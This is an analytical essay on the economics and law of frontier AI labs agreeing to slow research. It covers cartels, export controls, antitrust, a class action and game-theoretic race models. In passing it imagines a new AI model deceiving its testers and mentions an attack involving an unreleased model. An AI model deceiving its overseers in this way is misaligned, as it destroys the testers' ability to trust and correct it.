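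A company can gain from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Fixed costs, which are the same for firms of any size, often have this effect. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and embedded evaluators. A lab with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.2% of it, while a lab with revenue of $50 million pays 40%. If the small lab leaves the market and its customers bring the large lab more than $20 million a year in extra profit, the large lab gains from the law overall.

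*Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, which EconoTimes reprinted from The Conversation, argues that expensive safety standards could stop smaller competitors from catching up. The newsletter AI Frontiers makes a similar point about state AI laws, which require companies to have a separate compliance process for each state. Big firms with legal teams can manage this, but the relative cost is much higher for startups. The newsletter adds that New York dealt with this by limiting its proposals to the largest frontier models.

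A threshold of that kind removes most of the effect on small firms, and Amodei's plan also targets frontier companies. The burden then falls on a company that has just crossed the threshold and still has few customers. The cost of evaluation is unlikely to hold back even that company, because if it can afford to train a frontier model, it can probably afford the auditors too.

Open-weight developers have more to fear, since a rule could ban their business model altogether. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended them on a podcast in July 2026. The episode, *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), covers the growing push to restrict open models and the prospect of a handful of frontier labs dominating the industry. Horowitz believes that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition. He was speaking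 before the September proposals, so his argument is against restricting open models and applies to pacing only by extension. His firm also invests in startups, which benefit from cheap models.

The economist Luis Garicano links restrictions on open weights to the labs' profits. According to The Executive Brief, he argues that open weights threaten the profitability of frontier models, and that if companies scare others into forbidding them, the natural next step is to allow only "trusted developers".

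A safety rule could shut out open-weight models even if nobody designed it for that purpose. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every lab should restrict access to similar models it has already released. Because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, they conclude that participating developers shouldn't release the weights of frontier models at all, though they think releasing weaker ones is often valuable. Their reasoning is sound if the danger is real, but the rule would also free the leading labs from open-weight competition at the frontier, which now limits what they can charge.

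### A limit that works like a cartel

In a cartel, competitors agree to sell less so that they can charge more. The writer Cory Doctorow gives the harshest version of the view that a pacing agreement would work this way. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies lose money with every new customer and lose more with each generation of products, which the industry strenuously denies. The column's tagline is "If you can't impose switching costs, just eliminate the competition". Switching costs are whatever makes it expensive for a customer to leave. In a column published two days later, *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) suggests that the American giants would love to stop battling each other and be protected from China, and that they might have found the story that makes this possible.

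A pacing agreement limits research rather than sales, so it differs from an ordinary cartel. Larsen and Dean's cap would even give each lab far more computing power for customers, which should push prices down. The labs could save the money they spend on keeping up with one another. Suppose two labs each earn 100 a year, and each spends 40 on research only to stop the other from taking its customers. If both cut their research to 20, they keep the same customers and each gains 20. Customers pay the same prices but wait longer for better models.

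The gain disappears if a third lab keeps spending 40 and wins the customers with a better model. The cartel therefore has to include or shut out everyone who could build a competitive model, and the labs that endorsed pacing in September face both open-weight developers and Chinese ones. Doctorow's two wishes belong together because a truce among the American labs would be worth much less without protection from outsiders. If he is also right that the labs lose money on every use, cutting research would not be enough to make them profitable. They would also have to raise prices, which outsiders would make harder, or cut the cost of running their models.

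Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. The fall suggests that investors did not see the proposals as the start of a profitable cartel. But Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public, so the fall is better evidence of what investors expected for listed companies such as chip makers than of what the two labs stood to gain.

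### Chip export controls

Amodei openly asks for the measure that would hurt Chinese rivals most directly. According to EconoTimes, his plan includes strict limits on exporting AI chips to companies and countries that don't agree to prioritise safety, which could stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba from catching up. A lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. American labs gain when Chinese labs are held back in these ways, especially in markets outside the United States where the two compete on price.

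Unlike a cartel, export controls slow companies that never agreed to slow down. They are also part of Amodei's safety argument, because lengthening the American lead over China gives American labs more room to slow down. A lab that wanted time for alignment research and a lab that wanted fewer competitors would therefore both ask for export controls.

The effect of the controls depends partly on whether Chinese companies could ever qualify for the chips. If a Chinese company could get them by accepting the same safety rules and inspections as everyone else, the controls would be a bargaining tool, and the American labs would lose their protection once it accepted. If no Chinese company could ever qualify, Chinese buyers would have a stronger reason to develop their own chips, and the Chinese government would have less reason to join the global agreement that Amodei wants as his last step.

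Export controls don't help Anthropic compete with OpenAI or Google, which buy or make their chips in the same country. The limit on research matters much more than export controls for competition among American labs.

### Why slowing down can help followers

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the state of the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Siegler called the analogy imperfect, mainly because the labs had no formal agreement. The analogy also suits the labs' position because cars bunch up behind a safety car, so the driver in front keeps first place but loses the margin built up over previous laps.

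An invented example shows how much the leader could lose. A leading lab is nine months ahead of a follower, and both normally make one month of progress every month. The leader then runs at half speed. What happens to its lead depends on how the follower makes progress:

| Follower | Lead at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its own research and keeps running at full speed | 9 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |
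| Accepts the same limit and runs at half speed | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Copies each of the leader's models nine months after it appears | 9 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |

The table gives the lead in months of normal progress. At half speed, the leader makes six months of progress in a year while a follower outside the agreement makes twelve, so the lead shrinks from nine months to three. The follower catches up after a year and a half. If the agreement binds both, the lead stays at nine months, and the follower, also at half speed, would need eighteen months to reach the leader's present level.

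The follower in the last row relies on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it can only copy what the leader has already made. For the first nine months it continues at full speed, because it is still copying models that the leader built before slowing down. After that it also slows to half speed. It remains nine months behind, but the leader now makes only half as much progress in nine months, so the follower's models are closer in quality to the leader's than before.

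Customers may care more about that difference in quality than about release dates, so a leader could lose pricing power to a follower that never overtakes it. The leader could protect itself by keeping its strongest models internal, since distilling a model requires access to its outputs, but it would then have nothing better to sell than the follower does.

No real follower fits one row exactly. A company may do some research of its own, distil other companies' models, read published papers and hire people who know the leader's methods. The more a company relies on the leader, the less an agreement has to bind that company to slow it down.

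### Keeping the lead but losing time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines these sources of progress in a mathematical model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes about two countries, but the basic mechanism could also apply to labs. The follower moves forward through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × gap

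The gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the follower, and *δ* is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast when the follower is far behind, because there is a lot to learn, and slows as the follower catches up.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it would have to make the last part of that progress almost entirely through its own research. The six and twelve months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan derives the 81% from them, so none of these figures was measured at American or Chinese labs.

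A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead for good if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. The follower's research is weak in this scenario, so the leader needs to spend only about 0.86% of its computing power on capability research to stay ahead. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap of 15% is far above that. If the scenario is roughly right, American labs could accept quite a strict limit without being overtaken.

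Slowing down would still make the leader's advantage less useful. Gan shows that if the leader slows at all, the gap shrinks, and so does the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader later had to stop. In a simplified version of Gan's model with constant speeds, a year at half speed cuts the lead from six months of normal progress to three, and the catch-up time from twelve months to about eight. If the leader continues at half speed, the catch-up time settles at just under seven months and the follower never overtakes it. But the leader has lost some of the time it might need in an emergency, such as discovering that its newest AI model is deceiving its testers.

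An agreement that binds both sides avoids this loss as long as both obey it. Gan then asks what happens if one of them cheats. Suppose that both stop improving their models but keep adding chips. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns to computing power, the capacity to do research doubles only once a year. The visible gap between the two stays exactly the same, while a secret project to close it gets faster:

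| When the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to reach the leader's frozen level |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 |
| After one year | 8.6 |
| After two years | 5.7 |

This is the compute overhang, and a cheater can use the surplus before the agreement ends. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret project is fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

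More frequent inspections would solve the problem, but neither side will pay more for them than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, the agreement can hold only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, which stops being true after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from holding even at the start. If both sides also promised to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors checked that they did, cooperation would be more valuable and the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

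A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up even sooner. If it is six months behind and relies entirely on its own research, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main scenario. The leading American labs are probably closer to this case than the United States and China are. This gives the labs a practical reason to want embedded evaluators, who could notice a forbidden training run much sooner than occasional inspectors could.

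Gan's result depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. A temporary lead could matter to countries because of its military uses. A lab that secretly got ahead would profit less if selling the new model would reveal that it had cheated, though it could use the model in its own research.

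The same model gives a rough idea of which restraints on a follower would help a leader most. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which Gan treats as one possible effect of hardware restrictions, adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. These cuts differ in size, and Gan doesn't estimate how hard each would be to achieve. A 10% cut to either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. A leading lab could therefore gain as much from guarding its methods and blocking distillation as from export controls, and it can do much of that guarding and blocking without any agreement.

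### Whose interests an agreement would serve

The companies with a stake in pacing would gain from different versions of it:

| Company | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A lasting advantage, if the limit also binds its followers | Its lead, if they stay outside |
| Close second | Time to draw level under a common ceiling | The chance to overtake by racing |
| Late entrant | Time to catch up before it is large enough for the rules to apply | Freedom to grow quickly once they do apply |
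| Open-weight developer | A slower frontier that is easier to match | The right to release its best models |
| Chip seller | Steady orders, if labs move chips from research to customers | Sales to China, or sales everywhere under a limit on hardware |

A leading lab needs as many rivals as possible to join a pacing agreement, because any lab outside it can catch up while the leader holds back. The leader should also prefer a limit on the rate of progress to a common ceiling. A rate limit preserves the distance between labs, while a ceiling lets labs below it continue at full speed until they reach it. Pachocki's proposed common ceilings would therefore be worse for the leading lab than Amodei's speed limit, if the limits were otherwise equally strict.

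Late entrants and open-weight developers would do best by staying outside a pacing agreement while others slow down. They would lose most if the agreement started small and later became a law covering every capable model.

Several companies belong in more than one row. Meta develops its own frontier models and also releases open weights. Google competes with Anthropic and sells it computing power, so a rule that made Anthropic shift chips from research to serving customers would restrain a competitor of Google without reducing what Anthropic owes Google. Nvidia's chief executive signed the White House Accord, which limits neither chip purchases nor exports.

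### What antitrust law allows

Such agreements are suspect under American law for much the same reason that Doctorow distrusts them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without hearing any justification. An agreement to restrict output is a standard example, and output can include product development as well as sales.

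A court that saw a coordinated pause as a restriction on output would therefore not consider whether it made anyone safer. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't parties to any sale.

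A pacing agreement that slows research without stopping it may be easier to defend than a pause, but competitors would still be promising each other to develop their products more slowly.

How great the legal risk is depends on the design, as the different versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme show. All of them follow the same procedure:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
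2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and selling it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a lab may reasonably doubt that its rivals will follow. Labs that sign a formal agreement risk per se condemnation under antitrust law. Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all the labs' models and tells them all when to pause. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output. If a law requires the pause, the antitrust problem largely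 disappears, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy.

Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were. In Gan's model, an agreement needs better monitoring the longer it lasts, so the safest agreement in practice may also carry the most legal risk.

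### The subscribers' suit

*Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 19 September that American specialists in competition law feared a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement. The day before, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had made that claim in a proposed class action against the products' developers, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

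The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and that this would reduce the value customers get from paid subscriptions. According to Vanderpool's (2026) summary of the complaint, most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded publicly. The plaintiffs also trace the effort to the July staff statement, which mentioned the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

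The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and the public record from September is weak evidence of one. The four leaders endorsed only a general direction, and the July signatories did not bind their employers. The statements are still relevant because competitors can sometimes coordinate through public announcements, and private messages between the companies could change that assessment. The alleged harm is also hard to see so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new models since the plaintiffs sued.

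Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Felstead warned in June that a lab's lawyers would worry about years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, further class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, whom federal agencies can't restrain. A lab faces the same risk whether it wants to join a pacing agreement for safety or for profit.

### The dispute over a waiver

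According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose ways to structure the safety talks until the US government shows more leadership.

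Anthropic raised antitrust concerns before it began campaigning for pacing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2024 submission in which the company asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. The request could serve Anthropic's commercial interests, but the company didn't invent the legal problem in September 2026 to get an exemption for a slowdown.

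The risk of a cartel depends on what a waiver would cover. Labs can share test results, report accidents to one another and agree on how to run evaluations without limiting what anyone builds. A waiver for these talks would do little to help labs form a cartel, provided that officials or outside observers kept prices and release plans out of the discussion. A waiver for an agreement on the pace of research would permit the restriction that critics fear. Amodei's plan needs both kinds of cooperation, so a waiver for talks alone would not be enough to carry it out.

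Felstead, who wants more cooperation on safety, also opposes a general exemption, because the AI industry is already concentrated and companies could use an exemption to hide ordinary collusion. He would prefer that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue new guidance on when they would judge a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason. The two agencies had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 to 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Guidance has a serious weakness, however, because it only describes what federal agencies intend to do and wouldn't have stopped four subscribers from suing.

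A law that set the limits itself would protect the labs much better. In June Felstead called action by Congress the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. The federal law that Amodei proposed in November could set such limits and bind American competitors that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. That is useful for safety, and it would also suit a leader that wanted to keep its followers from catching up. Whether such a law protected the public or the leading labs would depend largely on details Congress would have to settle, such as the size at which the rules begin, the treatment of open-weight models, and whether a newcomer could reach the frontier by meeting the same safety standards as everyone else.

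## When a profit-seeking lab would agree to slow down: models of the race

A law could force a lab to slow down, but a voluntary agreement will last only if each lab expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Several economists have modelled that choice. The firms in their models care only about their own returns, and fear a disaster only because it would end them. The models therefore show when slowing down would be in a lab's interest even if nobody there cared about safety for its own sake.

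### The prisoner's dilemma and what it leaves out

Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each is tempted to betray the other, although both would do better if neither talked. For the labs, slowing down corresponds to staying silent and racing to betrayal.

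Whether the AI race has this structure depends on how bad a disaster would be. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, but the same arithmetic applies to two labs. The lab that builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one lab races, the slower one still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either races, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A lab that races against a slow rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

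Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so that the gain from racing is 20. A lab's expected payoffs are then:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs go slowly | 60 | 60 |
| The lab races and its rival goes slowly | 70 | 50 |
| The lab goes slowly and its rival races | 30 | 10 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 50 each instead of the 60 they would get by both going slowly. With a shared cost of 30, a lab does better by racing only if its rival races too, so both going slowly and both racing are stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag. To go slowly, each lab mainly needs assurance that the other will too.

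*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt at fairly low levels of risk. This happens when the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss from a catastrophe. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

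A lab that cared only about profit would have a different threshold, because the most it can lose is its own business. If winning would multiply the company's value by ten and a catastrophe would reduce it to zero, the threshold would be a 90% chance of catastrophe. So the same race can be a prisoner's dilemma for a lab's shareholders even when it is a stag hunt for humanity.

Both games also leave out time, because each player chooses once without seeing what the other does. Real labs choose again every week and can see much of what their rivals release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that players who meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Repetition doesn't help them cooperate if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both players betray. That removes the reason to cooperate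 in the round before, and so on back to the first.

In the repeated version by Abraham and colleagues, AGI might arrive in any round, so nobody knows which will be the last. Until then, the labs earn income from ordinary progress. They can hold each other to a slow pace if going slowly together earns them more in the meantime than racing together. But if the prize for being first outweighs the shared cost, cooperation becomes harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, because the labs then have less future income to protect.

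### Two labs and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, replaces the single choice with a continuous one. Fudenberg and Koh, who finished the paper twelve days after Amodei's September essay, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the fastest it can go. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, the rate at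 which disasters occur, stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold reaches their level.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when both advance.

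The racing strategy is to go at full speed all the time. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- Tied firms below the threshold race up to it, then advance at speed *g* so that they stay level with it.
- Tied firms somewhat above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level. The leader chooses how far above the threshold to go, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In some positions its best choice is never to pause.

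### When both labs would rather pace

The simplest case is two tied firms at the threshold, with a constant hazard *λ* above it. An income that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) today, where *r* is the discount rate. If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) without any danger, so

value of pacing = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If both race, their profits grow at the full rate, *α* − *β*, but a disaster may end them. The hazard acts as an addition to the discount rate:

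value of racing = 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Let *r* be 0.15 a year, *α* − *β* be 0.10 and *g* be 0.5:

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 |

A hazard of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. The two values meet there because pacing at half speed lowers the firms' annual growth by 0.05. In general they meet where *λ* equals (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Faster safety research makes an agreement more attractive because staying level with the threshold then reduces growth by less. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the firms would prefer pacing at any hazard above 0.02.

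These growth rates are far lower than what the labs expect. OpenAI's revenue projections for 2026 to 2030 imply growth of about 77% a year, or 0.57 in the continuous terms of the model. If pacing halved that rate, a lab would prefer to pace only if the hazard exceeded about 0.28, which is roughly a one-in-four chance of disaster every year. This is only a rough guide, because the model assumes that growth continues forever, and no company can sustain that rate. But it suggests that a lab with OpenAI's ambitions would need to think disaster quite likely, and fairly soon, to want a slowdown on these grounds alone.

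### The temptation to race anyway

At a hazard of 0.08, both firms would rather pace together than race together. This doesn't remove the temptation to race while the other paces. Suppose that *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.10, and that each firm has to choose one speed and keep to it forever:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm paces | 10 | 4.3 |
| The firm races | 12.5 | 7.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can see its rival speed up and respond at once. If the rival will race as soon as the firm does, breaking the agreement gets the firm 7.7 instead of 12.5, and 7.7 is less than the 10 it gets by keeping the agreement. A grim trigger is a strategy of pacing until someone breaks the agreement, then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms can sustain permanent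 pacing exactly when both prefer permanent pacing to racing.

Racing can sustain itself too. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens gets 7.7 by racing and 4.3 by pacing, so it races. Which outcomes are stable depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | In the example | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.05 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.10 | Both racing and pacing |
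| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.10 | Pacing, but not racing |

"Stable" means that neither firm could gain by changing its strategy if the other kept its own. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising one.

The upper cutoff is the level of risk above which a leading firm would slow down alone. By slowing briefly from full speed to *g*, the firm avoids the hazard but gives up growth worth (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival also slows, the firm recovers part of this loss because the rival takes less of its profit. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile at a lower risk than slowing alone.

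An agreement matters most between the two cutoffs. Below both, it would not hold, and above both, a firm at the threshold has reason to slow down even if its rival doesn't. The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)*β* apart, so an agreement could change the outcome over a wider range when each firm's progress hurts the other more.

A firm may lose little by trying to slow down first. In one example in the paper, a firm with a small lead slows down, finds that its rival keeps racing, and then races again. This gives it 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout, a loss of about 1.5%. The loss could be much larger if the firm waited longer to see whether its rival would follow.

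Waiting too long to agree can also remove the incentive to slow down. At a hazard of 0.08 in the example above, two tied firms would pause for up to about 2.3 years to let safety catch up, which is long enough for safety to cover the equivalent of 1.1 years of full-speed progress. Firms further above the threshold than that would earn more by racing. Labs that already believe capabilities have outrun safety might therefore have less commercial reason to slow down the longer they wait.

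### Why hidden models make pacing harder

The grim trigger works only if firms can see when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a lag between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it can't undo the lead, which keeps raising the cheater's profits until a disaster happens.

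Their formula, with the numbers above, gives the longest lag at which pacing can hold:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.051 | about 2.4 months |
| 0.055 | about 1 year |
| 0.06 | about 2 years |
| 0.08 | about 8 years |

When the firms only slightly prefer pacing, even a short period of secrecy can make cheating worthwhile. The lags look generous at higher hazards, but if the discount rate, profit growth and hazard were all ten times higher, each lag would be a tenth as long, so a one-year lag would shrink to about five weeks.

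Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by hosting embedded evaluators. A lab that wants a pacing agreement therefore has a commercial reason to allow inspection if its rivals do the same.

The model assumes that a hidden AI system is neither profitable nor dangerous until its release. The Hugging Face attack, in which an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role, shows that hidden systems can be dangerous before then. If they are dangerous immediately, secret racing is less tempting, because the risk comes earlier but the profit doesn't. But the model also sets a fixed top speed, so a firm can't use a secret AI system to speed up its own research. Recursive self-improvement would make this possible, which makes secret racing more tempting.

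Some of the model's other assumptions favour pacing, such as having only two firms, both of which can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Real labs disagree about how safe their models are, and a lab might believe that it is still below a threshold its rival thinks it has crossed. Pacing is harder in the model because development costs nothing, so slowing down saves no money, and because safety improves at the same rate however much firms invest in it. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would pace more readily if they cared about the harm a disaster did to other people.

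### Trust and the wish to stop second

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, models firms that can never restart once they stop. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends once both firms stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further growth would not be worth the risk even if its rival stood still.

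If each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each would prefer to stop second, because the second to stop keeps the better technology. When the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Firms may also suspect that their rival would never stop. If each firm would prefer to stop as long as the other did, they always race until disaster when trust is low, and may either stop immediately or race until disaster when trust is intermediate. Better monitoring can make this worse at first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has more reason to wait and see. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough. A lab's occasional reports about its progress might therefore help an agreement less than expected, and could even undermine it.

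*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is more pessimistic. It models a race to deploy AGI in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would hurt winner and loser equally. Because a player suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, the possible loss cancels out when the player compares deploying with waiting, and so doesn't deter anyone, however large it is. A larger loss even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

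The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway, so it fails if a lab can get its rival to slow down by slowing down itself, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. This might be true of a contest for military dominance, but OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and neither has driven the other out of the market. Tan's model fits the last stage of the race better than the present one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether AI development is a race at all, since going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish player.

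*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Up to a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from AGI. Beyond that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. In the University of Chicago article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, Bueno de Mesquita said that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. On this account, a lab could ask for rules out of self-interest without wanting to shut anyone out of the market.

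### The prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between labs. Each lab divides its computing power among research into more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Safety gets 5%, and the lab chooses how to split the rest. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

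Three labs compete for a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three labs are level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

In Gan's model, a lab slows down by another month only if the delay sufficiently reduces cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole race. If the three labs chose one research share together, they would accept a month's delay that cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A lab racing the others requires a cut of about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 because a delay reduces its chance of winning the prize.

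| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that delays the end by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06% by itself, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. A lab that hopes to lead by example would sacrifice a lot for a modest gain in safety.

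### Open source and the White House Accord

According to Gan, the labs would slow down as much as they do under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would then work from one shared frontier, so no lab could get ahead and speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so each lab would take the full danger into account.

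Real open-weight releases are quite different, because the company has usually had time to use the model first and can keep its training methods secret. Gan points out that such delays and private research would bring back part of the contest, and that foreign rivals could also use the published findings. The model of the race also leaves out the cost of research. In practice, a lab that had to give away every discovery might struggle to pay for its next training run, and would have a strong incentive to hide its best ideas.

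Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord to slow the race, because it requires safety controls and audits but lets each lab decide how much capability research to do. A lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits might lead labs to do more safety work. But if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% and used all the rest for capability research, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on capability research, the probability would be about 4%.

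Gan's prediction that the Accord won't slow the race hardly depends on the details of the model, but the prediction that a voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't hold depends on them much more. In the model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so it can't respond when a rival speeds up. That rules out the grim trigger, which holds a voluntary agreement together in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The Accord's outside auditors could make a later pacing agreement easier to sustain if they told each lab what its rivals were building, but the Accord doesn't require the companies to make audit results public.

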